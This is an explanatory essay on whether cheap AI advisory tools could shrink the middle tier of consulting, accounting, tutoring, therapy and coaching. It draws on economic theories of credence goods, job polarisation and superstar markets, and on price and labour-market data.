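# Will AI Advisory Tools Hollow Out Mid-Tier Professional Services?

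## What mid-tier advice is and what hollowing out would mean

Professional advice is a service in which a person with more knowledge or experience helps a client decide, learn or change something. Management consultants, lawyers, accountants, tutors, therapists and coaches all sell it, at very different prices. Chatbots and other AI tools now offer much of the same help for a few dollars a month. One prediction is that the market for advice will "hollow out", with most clients settling for a cheap tool, a few still paying for the best humans, and the competent, moderately expensive advisers in between losing their clients. The idea resembles job polarisation, in which low-paid and high-paid jobs grow while those in between decline.

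The statistical category "professional services" is narrower than this. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) defines it to include law, accounting, management consulting, architecture, engineering, research, advertising and market research. Tutoring and therapy usually count as education and health, but their clients also pay a knowledgeable person for time and attention, so the same question applies to them.

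### What the client pays for

Advice includes information, such as the tax rule, the missing step in the algebra or the going rate for a warehouse lease. It also includes judgement about what a particular client should do when the rule does not settle the matter. Many clients also pay for motivation. The strength coach Shai Ariola, for example, offers "proactive check-ins" to clients on more expensive plans when they stop updating their training logs (Ariola, 2026, *Tier 1 vs Tier 2 vs Premium*). Some clients want a person who answers for the result. In Boston Consulting Group's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule (FSS) Price List* (2024), the senior partner "serves as project accountable official". *Professional Services in 2040*, a forecast by the consultancy Innovation Vista, also lists capacity (trained people for a rush of work that the client cannot staff) and the routine production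 of models, memos and slides.

Clients have trouble telling good advice from bad. A company that follows a consultant's plan and then grows cannot know how it would have done without the plan. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as those where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) compares this with a rival definition, under which buyers know what they want, such as organic food, but find it hard to check whether they got it. Advice has both problems. A parent may not know how many lessons a child needs or, afterwards, how good they were.

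Dulleck and Kerschbamer sort the resulting problems into undertreatment (a client with a hard problem gets a simple, inadequate service), overtreatment (a client with an easy problem gets an elaborate one) and overcharging (the client gets the simple service and pays for the elaborate one). How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the buyer can check. Suppose a driver pays only if the car runs, and cannot see the repair. The mechanic will do a cheap repair that works and bill for an expensive one, since doing the expensive one would only add cost. If the driver can inspect the old part, false billing stops working, and the mechanic is tempted to replace parts that were fine if that job earns more. The gap in knowledge seems to have real effects. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family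 to undergo one of seven major operations.

In their model, sellers have reason to set honest prices if customers are much alike, if it would cost too much to get the diagnosis and the treatment from different sellers, and if buyers can either verify what the seller did or have legal protection against an inadequate service. Advice often doesn't meet the last condition. The warranty entry is "not applicable" on Boston Consulting Group's list, in McKinsey's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2024) and in Management Concepts' *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule FSS Price List* (2026), though the form covers goods as well as services.

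So buyers rely on signals. McKinsey promises that everyone in its strategy roles holds at least one degree from a highly ranked university, and Boston Consulting Group advertises that fewer than 2% of applicants get an offer. Not every credential raises fees. Among American engineering consultants who work for fees, holders of a doctorate charged a median of $50 an hour more than respondents as a whole, according to IEEE-USA InSight, while a Professional Engineer licence made no difference.

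Advisers probably charge for time partly because buyers can count hours but cannot see quality. The other reason is that an adviser cannot sell the same hour of attention twice. Ariola tells clients that the choice of plan depends on "how much of me you actually need". For $199.89 a month, the client gets a custom programme, a monthly half-hour call and replies within two business days. For $449.89, the client gets two calls, a written or recorded review every week and replies within one day. The closest supervision costs $899.

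### Three tiers

Software prices depend less on hours worked, because one more client costs the seller very little. *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) lists US prices for ChatGPT of $8, $20 and $200 a month. The cheapest paid plan costs $96 a year, and the same subscription serves as the bottom tier for consulting, tutoring, therapy and coaching.

Higher-end prices are easiest to find for consulting, out of the four, because firms that sell to the US government publish hourly rates. The three price lists mentioned above all cover the same category, management and financial consulting.

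| Role | Management Concepts (July 2026) | McKinsey (September 2024) | Boston Consulting Group (year to September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leader | Project Executive, $194.04 | Senior Partner, $1,193.57 | Senior Partner, $1,273.13 |
| Runs the project | Project Manager, $139.16 | Engagement Manager, $834.40 | Project Leader, $811.38 |
| Junior | Business Analyst 1, $73.50 | Business Analyst, $339.45 | Senior Associate, $461.02 |

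The dates differ, so the gaps are approximate, but they are large. The most expensive person on the consulting price list of Management Concepts, a training and consulting firm outside Washington, is a top-grade subject matter expert at $318.50 an hour. That is less than the hourly rate for a McKinsey analyst, a role that requires one year of experience. Management Concepts is a fair example of a mid-tier adviser, meaning a competent human adviser or firm that charges well above the cheapest option and well below the elite, and mainly sells standard work done reliably.

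Coaches charge an average of about $234 an hour worldwide, according to the 2025 study by the International Coaching Federation, the main professional body. *How Much Does Executive Coaching Cost (2026)?*, from nextlevel.coach, cites that figure and gives an average of about $350 for executive coaches, with a range up to $3,000. An ordinary coach at $234 is mid-tier, and the few near $3,000 are at the top.

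Tutoring and therapy have the same tiers. The middle tier includes the local tutor and the fully booked licensed therapist. The top tier includes the tutor whom parents hire by reputation for entrance exams and the private clinician who takes no insurance. Insurance complicates price comparisons in therapy because a patient may be weighing $8 a month against a copayment well below the therapist's fee.

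### Co-pilots and autonomous tools

Both advisers and clients can use AI in these markets. A co-pilot is an AI tool that assists a human who remains responsible for the work. An autonomous tool does the advisory work itself, with or without later human review. ChatGPT, for example, is a co-pilot when a consultant uses it to draft a memo, and an autonomous tool when a client asks it for advice instead of asking a consultant. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in credence goods markets, describes expert advice as shifting from dealings between humans to a mixture of humans and AI, with AI mostly in the seller's role.

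Some arrangements fall near the line between co-pilot and autonomous tool. A therapist who reads and rewrites every message a chatbot drafts is using a co-pilot. A firm that sends a chatbot's plans straight to clients, with a qualified person checking one in fifty, is running an autonomous tool, even if the plans carry the firm's name. The difference matters because a co-pilot changes what mid-tier advisers can offer and at what cost, whereas an autonomous tool lets clients bypass them.

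### Hollowing out as something one can measure

Hollowing out is a fall in the middle tier's share of clients, work or revenue while the cheap and expensive tiers both gain share. Testing for it requires choosing a market, setting price boundaries between the tiers and comparing shares at two dates. It also requires a rule for firms that cross a boundary. If a mid-tier firm raises its fees by half and then counts as part of the expensive tier, the middle tier's measured share falls even though the same people do the same work. Sorting the firms once, at the starting date, avoids this.

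Whether a market has hollowed out can depend on whether shares are measured by clients or by revenue. In an invented market of 1,000 clients, 350 use a tool at $96 a year, 600 pay a mid-tier adviser $2,000 and 50 pay an elite adviser $20,000. If half the mid-tier clients switch to the tool, the middle's share of clients falls from 60% to 30%, the cheap tier's rises from 35% to 65% and the top's stays at 5%. By this measure, the market has shifted towards the cheap tier without hollowing out. But the middle's share of revenue falls from 54% to 36%, while the cheap tier's rises from 1.5% to nearly 4% and the top's from 45% to 60%. That meets the definition of hollowing out, even though elite advisers have gained no clients or revenue. Revenue shares are therefore weak evidence unless they are reported with the totals.

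Much of what people cite as evidence of hollowing out is evidence of something else, such as a fall in demand for all human advice, which would take clients from elite firms as well as mid-tier ones. PwC finds that professional services made up 11.6% of job adverts worldwide in 2025, after a gradual decline since 2019. It sorts the adverts by sector rather than by what employers charge, so the decline could reflect a shrinking middle, a fall across all tiers, or neither.

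Falling fees are also different from hollowing out. The average fee for an hour of coaching fell slightly, from $244 in 2022, according to the International Coaching Federation's *2023 ICF Global Coaching Study* (2023), to the later figure of $234. Yet between the two studies the number of coaches rose 15% to 122,974, and revenue rose from $4.56 billion to $5.34 billion, according to the federation's *Coaching Industry Continues Global Growth With 5.34 Billion USD Revenue* (2025).

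*AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%, with "mid-tier graduates" hit hardest, while effects in Denmark stayed below 1%. "Mid-tier" here refers to the graduates' ranking, not the fees of the firms that would have hired them, so elite firms that stop recruiting beginners contribute to the decline just as mid-tier firms do.

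A firm's decision to change its own staffing is closely related. Large advisory firms have long worked as pyramids, in which a few partners win the work and many juniors carry it out. Hunt Scanlon's *How AI Is Reshaping the Talent Pyramid* (2025) quotes a consultant saying that the pyramid is "collapsing from the bottom", and Bloomberg Government's *AI Quietly Rewrites Professional Services Firms’ Talent Model* (2026) describes AI as squeezing the old ratio of juniors to partners. A mid-tier accountancy that replaces half its trainees with software but keeps its clients and fees has changed a great deal internally, but its place in the market is the same.

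One case that strains the definition is a practice that loses clients but keeps its revenue. Suppose a mid-tier practice has 100 clients at $2,000 each and loses 30 of them to a chatbot. The 70 who remain care less about price, so the practice raises its fee to about $2,860, which brings revenue back to $200,000. Economists call this kind of price increase a selection effect. If the whole middle tier follows this pattern and the clients it loses move to the two ends, it has hollowed out by clients. The change can be much harder to see by revenue. The middle takes in as many dollars as before, and its share falls only because the two ends now take in more. The owner of the practice may notice little, but the 30 clients who left no longer have a human adviser.

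The opposite case is a middle tier that wins clients while its profit shrinks, perhaps because competition forces it to pass on every saving from AI. This is not hollowing out as long as the tier keeps its share, since the definition does not include profit. It may be an early warning, because owners who earn too little eventually close or sell, but until clients or work move, the change is in who keeps the gains from AI. A middle tier can also hollow out while growing. If it grows by 5% while the tiers above and below it grow by 30%, it is losing share and so meets the definition, even if none of its firms is struggling.

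### The argument in five premises

Popular versions of the prediction tend to rank industries by risk. AlgeriaTech's *The Overlooked Casualties*, a typical one, puts general management consulting in the most endangered group and law and accounting in a safer one, because compliance rules and client relationships protect part of their work. Underneath such rankings is an argument with five premises:

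1. AI tools do much of what mid-tier advisers sell, at far lower cost.
2. The clients of mid-tier advisers accept the tools as a substitute.
3. Mid-tier advisers cannot use the same tools to restore their advantage.
4. The top advisers keep their lead or widen it.
5. New demand does not refill the middle.

Whether AI tools can give good advice and whether clients will use them are separate premises because advice is a credence good, meaning that clients often cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. They may therefore adopt a tool that gives bad advice or reject one that gives good advice. They may also want something a tool does not supply, such as a person to blame.

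The hollowing-out argument assumes that advisers' own use of AI will not win back the business they lose, for instance because clients and rivals have the same tools. This could be true even though advisers are not ignoring AI. *Tech, talent and operating models*, a report on mid-tier accountancy firms by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, found that more than nine in ten respondents said technology plays a key role in delivering their strategy.

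Whether the top keeps its lead depends partly on which tasks the tools take over. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues distinguish technology that handles the less expert tasks, which can raise specialists' pay by increasing demand for them, from technology that puts expert skills within reach of more people, which can lower their pay. If the top loses its lead too, clients leave expensive human advisers as well as mid-priced ones, and human advice declines in general. The middle could lose many of its old clients and still hold its share if cheap advice draws in people who never paid for any and some of them go on to hire a human.

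## Polarisation: how automation removed jobs from the middle

The prediction that technology will empty out the middle began with research on national labour markets. In the 1990s most labour economists held that computers favoured skilled workers over unskilled ones. That view fitted the rise in graduates' pay but did not explain what computers do that makes graduates more valuable. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) addressed this by treating every job as a bundle of tasks and asking which of them a computer could take over.

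### The task model

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Keeping records and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line are both routine. Driving through city traffic was not routine in 2003, although most adults could do it, because nobody could write down the rules drivers follow. Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace people in routine work, both clerical and manual, and to have little effect on non-routine manual work such as cleaning. They expected computers to make people more productive in non-routine analytic and interactive work. Their examples of such work include medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing others, which covers a good part of what advisers do.

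The mathematics is short. Output is

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is non-routine labour, $C$ is computer capital and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds $C$ to $L_R$, a computer can stand in for a clerk one for one, and no employer will pay more for a unit of routine work than the computer costs. As computing gets cheaper, the routine wage falls with it. Firms then use more routine input in total, which raises the value of each hour of non-routine work. A lawyer with a complete bibliographic search, for example, does better research than one without. Workers who could do either kind of task move towards the non-routine kind.

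The paper checks this against descriptions of American jobs from 1960 to 1998. On a scale that sets the 1960 average at 50, non-routine interactive work rose to 62 by 1998. Routine clerical work rose slightly until about 1980 and then fell to 44. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest.

### Why the middle lost

This model does not yet explain why automation removes jobs from the middle of the pay scale. *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004) documented that routine tasks are concentrated there. In American data, 63% of workers in the middle third of the wage distribution had jobs requiring an above-average amount of routine cognitive work, against 37% in the bottom third and 43% in the top third. Machines that do routine work therefore remove the jobs of bookkeepers and skilled machine operators, and leave those of shelf fillers and managers.

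Goos and Manning then looked at what had happened to employment in Britain.

| Occupations, best paid first | Change in share of UK employment, 1979–1999 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Professionals | +3.7 |
| Managers and administrators | +5.6 |
| Associate professionals and technicians | +4.5 |
| Craft workers | −7.9 |
| Plant and machine operatives | −5.2 |
| Clerical and secretarial workers | −2.1 |
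| Personal and protective services | +3.5 |
| Other manual occupations | −3.4 |
| Sales | +1.3 |

The three best-paid groups gained 13.8 points between them, the next three lost 15.2, and the three worst-paid gained only 1.4. So British polarisation was mostly a shift towards the best-paid work. Advisers also gained, as the number of management consultants and business analysts rose by 335%, from about 19,000 to 82,000, while total employment rose by 12%.

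In the United States, the growth at the bottom came from service jobs such as food service, cleaning and personal care. Autor and David Dorn found in a 2013 paper that the share of working hours spent in these jobs rose by about 30% between 1980 and 2005, after decades of being flat or falling. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their workers without degrees moved into service jobs.

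Daron Acemoglu and Autor gave the argument its formal version in 2011. They put all tasks on a line from 0 (simplest) to 1 (most complex) and divide workers into low-, medium- and high-skilled. Each group does the tasks at which it is relatively best, so the line splits into three stretches, with boundaries at $I_L$ and $I_H$. Buyers spend the same amount on every task, which means that a group's share of all income is simply the length of its stretch. For the medium group,

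$$w_M M = (I_H - I_L)\,Y$$

where $w_M$ is the group's wage, $M$ the number of workers in it and $Y$ total output.

Suppose the medium-skilled group does the tasks from 0.3 to 0.7, and a machine becomes cheaper than people for those from 0.4 to 0.6. The group loses half its tasks, and if nobody moved, its pay would halve relative to the other two groups. But at the lower wage, employers would rather hire medium-skilled workers for the hardest tasks that low-skilled workers used to do and the easiest that high-skilled workers used to do. The medium group recovers part of its loss by taking these tasks, but still ends up worse off relative to both other groups. Whether low-skilled pay then falls relative to high-skilled pay depends on which of those two groups' tasks most of the displaced workers take.

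More recent accounts of polarisation give new tasks a central role alongside automation, as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) do in *Tasks At Work*. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940, though the new work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old.

### Doubts about the pattern

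Pay at the bottom never fitted the theory well. If demand for low-paid work rose relative to demand for middling work, its relative pay should have risen too, but in Britain it fell. Goos and Manning found that women's entry into the workforce explained little of this, and suggested weaker unions and lower minimum wages as other possible causes. In the published version, *Lousy and lovely jobs*, Goos and Manning (2007) nevertheless calculated that polarisation could explain one-third of the growth in the gap between median and low wages, and half of the growth in the gap between high and median wages.

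Other economists have questioned whether the bottom grew at all. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn sorted American workers by their own wages instead of by the average pay of their occupation. They found that the middle had shrunk since 1973 because more people earned high wages, while the share on low wages fell slightly. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers concluded in 2025 that the American labour market was no longer polarising, because low-paid and middle-paid occupations were both losing jobs while high-paid ones grew. Wage inequality also fell after the pandemic, when a shortage of workers, rather than AI, pushed up low pay. Within three years, this undid about a third of four decades' growth in American wage inequality, according to research that Schaal (2025) reviews in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*.

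Polarisation therefore looks more like a good description of a few decades of computerisation than a general law about technology.

### From clerks to advisers

The middle tier of a profession can be well above the middle of the national pay scale. In 1979 the median British management consultant or business analyst earned 55% more than the median worker. Computers took over work in the middle of the national scale, but they either did not affect these consultants and analysts or helped them.

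Advice also differs at the bottom end, where the machine itself provides the cheap service. Low-paid jobs grew in the earlier wave of automation because machines could not clean, care for people or wait at tables, so a displaced clerk could become a care assistant. For an accountant who loses standard work to an $8-a-month chatbot, growth in the cheap tier would mean more subscriptions but hardly any jobs to move into.

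The kind of task that machines can do has also changed. In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. For decades this limit protected non-routine work from automation, because programmers could not write rules that nobody could state. Autor and Thompson argue that AI has largely escaped the limit, since it learns from examples instead of instructions. In 2003 Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology under development that had so far played little part in computerisation. Their list of work that computers would assist included medical diagnosis and legal writing, which people now ask chatbots to do.

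Schaal uses AI models to estimate which jobs AI threatens, scoring about 19,000 work tasks on features that ought to make them easy or hard for any AI system, such as how much training data exists and how much people vary in how well they do them. Management, science and engineering are the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Exposure rises with pay. If AI replaces workers in the exposed tasks, it will put pressure on the upper part of the national pay scale and narrow pay gaps. Autor has similarly suggested that AI might reverse polarisation by letting more people take decisions that now need an expert. However, Schaal's scores estimate what AI could eventually automate and don't account for how employers behave. Schaal also finds that tasks that depend on tacit knowledge tend to pay more, and thinks this gives senior staff some protection. If Autor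 and Thompson are right about how AI learns, that protection may not last.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson argue that which part of a job a machine takes over matters more than how much of it. They open with two American occupations that both seemed likely to disappear forty years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them with the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose 39% and their numbers fell 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and shelving. Their wages fell 13% and their numbers rose 175%.

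Automation can affect pay by changing how many people are able to do a job. When a machine takes over the easier tasks, fewer people can do what remains, so pay rises. When it takes over the harder tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in task descriptions was. Where an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%. They also found a separate effect through demand, in which losing tasks of any kind tends to reduce both an occupation's jobs and its pay. The data predate generative AI.

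An accountant who looks after small companies for a fixed annual fee chases receipts, enters figures, prepares the accounts, advises the owner on whether to take money out as salary or dividends, and answers the tax office when it queries a return. If software reads the receipts and drafts the accounts, the advice and the disputes remain, but someone with a year's training in bookkeeping can no longer make a living from the simpler work. Accountants who can do the rest are scarcer and can charge more per hour, although each client needs fewer hours.

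Suppose instead that the tool works out the best mix of salary and dividends and writes a sound reply to the tax office. Somebody still has to get the papers from a disorganised owner, explain the answer and press for a decision. Many people could learn to do that in a few weeks. If the rules let them, they will enter the trade, and qualified accountants will earn less from their years of training. Autor and Thompson expect something similar in medicine, where tools that diagnose well could let nurse practitioners do work now reserved for doctors. They also expect the medical profession to resist.

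The same tool can have opposite effects on workers in one firm. Drafting accounts is routine for a partner but the hardest thing a trainee does, so software that drafts accounts raises the value of the partner's remaining work and lowers the value of the trainee's. Autor and Thompson describe this split among software engineers, where code generation frees senior staff for design but takes away the work juniors used to prove themselves.

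Hollowing out requires the middle to lose share to both ends, which happens in neither version of the accountant's future. If automation removes the easy tasks, a smaller group of more expensive accountants remains and may keep most of the clients. If it removes the hard ones, cheaper advisers fill the trade and fees fall. The argument also assumes that people keep some necessary part of the job. In chess and Go, teams of humans and machines briefly beat either alone, until human help no longer improved the machines' play. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way, and a co-pilot for advisers could be just as temporary.

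### Pay at the top in Beijing

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence that generative AI pushes down high pay instead of removing mid-level jobs, in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*. They collected about five million online job adverts from 2018 to 2024 and had five language models rate how exposed each occupation was to generative AI. They gave each of 1,383 neighbourhoods an exposure score based on the jobs advertised there in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. They then tested whether advertised pay in the more exposed neighbourhoods diverged from pay elsewhere after 2022.

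A neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed to AI than another had advertised wages about 14% lower than the earlier pattern implied. The estimate allows for the crackdown on technology companies, the recovery from Covid and the property slump. When the researchers randomly reassigned the exposure scores 500 times, only two reassignments produced a more extreme result. Greater exposure was associated with higher pay where workers had little education and lower pay where they had a master's degree or more. The researchers suggest this is because AI lets less-qualified people do coding, writing and analysis, while graduates keep crowding into the same districts to compete for the remaining jobs.

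There are good reasons to be careful with this result. The study uses advertised pay, not what employees or advisers earn, and covers only Beijing, which has an unusual concentration of technology firms. The effect was strongest in 2023, and by 2024 it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In a stricter test of the study's two explanations, neither passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.178 and p = 0.436). The biggest problem is that wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021 and were already falling before ChatGPT's release. Checks found no significant difference in trends before 2022, but they rest on only two earlier years. The study makes a fall in pay for highly educated workers plausible, but it cannot separate mid-tier advisers from elite ones, since both work in the exposed districts.

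### What the model implies for mid-tier advisers

Other researchers still expect a hollow middle. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, predict a "barbell", with the owners of AI systems at one end and a small group of workers at the other, whom buyers pay extra because they are verifiably human. In the middle, they expect "good-enough" machine output to remove the scarcity that kept ordinary knowledge work well paid. The barbell describes who captures value, not how many people have jobs. They concede that the closest precedent goes against their forecast, because factories mostly drove down artisans' earnings instead of making their work a luxury.

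They expect the squeeze to be strongest where work is standardised and buyers can easily check its quality, and weaker where errors have serious consequences or the law requires a responsible human. Mid-tier advice is standardised, but buyers often can't easily judge its quality. They also place therapy and tutoring among the jobs whose value lies in a person's attention. On that view, an ordinary therapist could belong at the premium end, although McGurk and Khachaturov doubt that this end can support many livelihoods.

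For Acemoglu and Autor's model to produce a similar result inside a profession, AI would have to take over a middle band of its tasks, and mid-tier advisers would have to specialise in that band. Both conditions are doubtful. Chatbots easily handle factual questions and first drafts, which are among the simplest advisory tasks. If AI starts with the simplest tasks and works upwards, the people it displaces will crowd into the middle, making mid-tier advice cheaper without hollowing out the middle. Nor are mid-tier advisers clearly the specialists in standard work, since elite firms also employ many juniors to do it.

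Even with both conditions met, the model covers only how workers choose between tasks, not how clients choose between an adviser at $200 an hour and one at $1,200. It can explain why a mid-tier adviser's work might lose value, but not why clients would move to elite advisers.

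## Superstar markets: when the best advisers can serve everyone

In his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*, the economist Sherwin Rosen gave a reason why clients might move to the best sellers. He wanted to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who are almost as good. In a superstar market, the best sellers can serve many buyers at once, so small differences in quality produce very large differences in earnings. Economists have since applied the idea to chief executives, lawyers and financiers.

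### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen's first condition is that buyers cannot make up for lower quality by buying more. Hearing several mediocre singers in a row does not add up to one outstanding performance. A farmer, by contrast, can replace one fast fruit picker with two slow ones, and so will never pay the fast picker more than the two slow ones cost together.

The second condition is that one performance can reach many buyers at little extra cost. A recording costs about the same to make whether a thousand people hear it or a million, whereas a plumber can mend only one sink at a time. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) compares American pay in both kinds of job. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4. The comparison is crude, since acting and driving differ in many other ways, but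 it fits the theory.

Together, the two conditions make earnings rise faster than talent. An adviser's earnings are price multiplied by number of clients, and a better adviser can get more of both. If being 10% better lets an adviser charge 10% more and attract 10% more clients, earnings rise by 21%. When extra clients cost almost nothing to serve, the best adviser can attract far more than 10% extra.

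### Ten advisers and a hundred clients

A hypothetical market illustrates the effect on mid-tier advisers. Ten advisers have quality scores of 100, 99 and so on down to 91. A hundred clients each need one adviser and value each point of quality at $1. Serving a client costs every adviser the same amount, including what the adviser could earn in another job.

Suppose each adviser can serve ten clients. All ten advisers are then busy, and the weakest, of quality 91, charges only enough to cover costs. A client will pay $9 more for quality 100 than for quality 91, so the best adviser charges $9 above cost and earns $90 above cost from ten clients. The adviser of quality 95 earns $40 above cost.

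Now suppose each adviser can serve all hundred clients. The second-best adviser would rather work at cost than have no clients, so the best can charge only $1 above cost. All hundred clients accept, and the best adviser earns $100 above cost. The other nine advisers earn nothing and leave. The table adds two cases in between.

| Quality of adviser | Earnings above cost if each can serve 10 clients | If 20 | If 50 | If 100 |
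|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $90 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 99 | $80 | $80 | $50 | $0 |
| 98 | $70 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| 97 | $60 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| 96 | $50 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| 95 | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 91 to 94 | $0 to $30 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All ten together | $450 | $300 | $150 | $100 |

The middle of the market disappears, but the best adviser gains only $10. Clients gain the most, because each now gets advice of quality 100 for $1 above cost. Each client is $8 better off than before, for a total gain of $800, while advisers as a group lose $350.

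To make a large fortune, an adviser needs a larger market as well as greater capacity. In a country of a hundred towns like this one, where technology lets one adviser serve all 10,000 clients, the best adviser would earn $10,000 if still one point ahead of the next. The lead would probably be smaller among a thousand advisers, but even a tenth of a point would be worth $1,000, more than ten times what the best adviser in a single town used to earn.

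As capacity grows, the weakest advisers leave the market first, followed by those in the middle. By the last column, the cheap and expensive tiers have merged, and the best adviser is also the cheapest one worth hiring. This differs somewhat from the hollowing out that people predict for advice, in which both tiers grow while the middle shrinks.

### Television as a test

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, was the first to test Rosen's prediction directly, forty years after Rosen made it, using the spread of local television in the United States. Before television, a successful entertainer played to a few hundred people at a time. A local station multiplied that audience. In the early years, technical limits forced stations to film most shows live and near their own antennas, so each new station worked like a giant theatre that opened in one city but not in others.

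In Koenig's version of the theory, theatres of different sizes each hire one entertainer, and the bigger theatres hire the better ones. An entertainer whose talent ranks in the top fraction $p$ of the profession earns

$$w(p) \propto p^{-(\alpha+\beta)/\phi}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how unequal the theatres are, $\beta$ measures how unequal the talents are, and $\phi$ measures how hard it is to serve a large audience. Television lowers $\phi$, which makes the exponent larger. Suppose $(\alpha+\beta)/\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.65. An entertainer at the top 1% mark used to earn 3.2 times as much as one at the top 10% mark, and now earns 4.5 times as much. At the top 0.1% mark the ratio goes from 10 to 20. So the gains should become steeper towards the very top.

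Koenig used the censuses from 1940 to 1970 to study actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. Koenig compared changes in entertainers' pay in places that got a station with changes in places that had none yet. The government ranked places for stations by fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in entertainment could not make a station arrive earlier.

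A local television station raised the share of entertainers who were among the country's top 1% of earners from 4% to about 8%, roughly doubling their number. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of national pay rose by about half, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of entertainers fell in every pay range from the 25th to the 90th percentile, and the share in low-paid work grew. Entertainment employment fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, though the 95% range runs from about 1% to more than 20%.

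Three checks support the idea that television caused the changes at the top. In 1948 regulators discovered an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Places that narrowly missed out on a station because of the freeze saw no growth in top pay. Top pay also did not grow for doctors, engineers or managers in the places that did get stations. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, filming moved to national centres and the extra local stars disappeared.

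Korla Pandit's career followed this course. Pandit was an organist who pretended to be Indian and played in a jewelled turban on a Los Angeles station. Readers of a local television magazine voted Pandit the personality "most deserving of national recognition", but Pandit never became nationally famous. By the 1960s Pandit was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings.

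Television mostly enriched people who already earned high incomes. Koenig traced the stars of 1950 back to the 1940 census and found that about 60% of them had been in the top tenth of earners before television. In an earlier summary of the research, *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages* (2020), Koenig reported that the audiences of star entertainers quadrupled, while a local station raised pay at the 99th percentile by around 17%. These figures cover slightly different groups, but they suggest that stars' pay can grow much more slowly than their audiences.

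This study comes closest of all the historical evidence to showing a hollowed-out profession. But its entertainers competed for viewers who could all enjoy the same show, whereas clients usually want advice about their own situation.

### Star tutors in South Korea

Exam preparation is a kind of advice in which many clients have the same problem. South Korea's university entrance exam of November 2026 had 551,864 applicants. A lecture that explains one type of question well is useful to most of them, and online teaching companies sell recordings of star lecturers.

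Hyun Woo-jin, who teaches mathematics for the company Megastudy, earns an estimated 20 billion won or more a year (about $14 million at 1,450 won to the dollar), according to Jang Yoon-woo (2026) in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business*. Lee Ji-young, who teaches social studies, says she has taught 4.5 million students and has earned at least 10 billion won every year since 2014, Kim Sung-hoon (2026) reported in the same newspaper. A tutor who sees pupils one at a time could not earn nearly this much.

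Megastudy's prices also resemble those in the invented market, where the best adviser serves everyone at a fairly low price. Its online courses for high-school students cost an average of about 119,000 won ($82) in the first half of 2026. High-school students who took private tuition in 2025 spent an average of 793,000 won a month on it, so a family can buy a famous lecturer's course for a fraction of its monthly tuition bill.

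Star tutors have not replaced ordinary ones in Korea. Families there spent 27.5 trillion won on private tuition in 2025, and Hyun's estimated income is less than a thousandth of that. Total spending fell by 5.7% from 2024 and the share of pupils taking tuition fell to 75.7%, while spending per participating pupil rose by 2%. Jang presents this as money concentrating in one part of the market. Spending did become concentrated on fewer pupils, and richer households spent over three times as much per child as poor ones, but the figures do not show how much moved from ordinary tutors to famous ones or whether AI played any part.

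The star's employer also faces limits on what it can charge. Megastudy raised its average price for online high-school courses by about 17% in the first half of 2026. Revenue from high-school students stayed flat, which suggests it sold fewer courses, and operating profit fell by 15.5%.

### Chatbots made from one expert

AI might extend superstar economics from lectures to advice because a chatbot, unlike a recorded lecture, can at least in part answer a question about one pupil's mistakes. A company builds a chatbot on an expert's books, talks and interviews, and sells access by the month.

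The best-documented case is Good Inside, the parenting company of the psychologist Becky Kennedy. According to Fortune (2026), it charges between $23.25 and $28 a month, passed 100,000 subscribers in the third quarter of 2025, and increased its revenue for the year by over 50%, to more than $34 million. The company says its chatbot, GiGi, gives parents ["Dr. Becky's POV"] on every question. A month's subscription costs about a tenth as much as an average hour with a coach.

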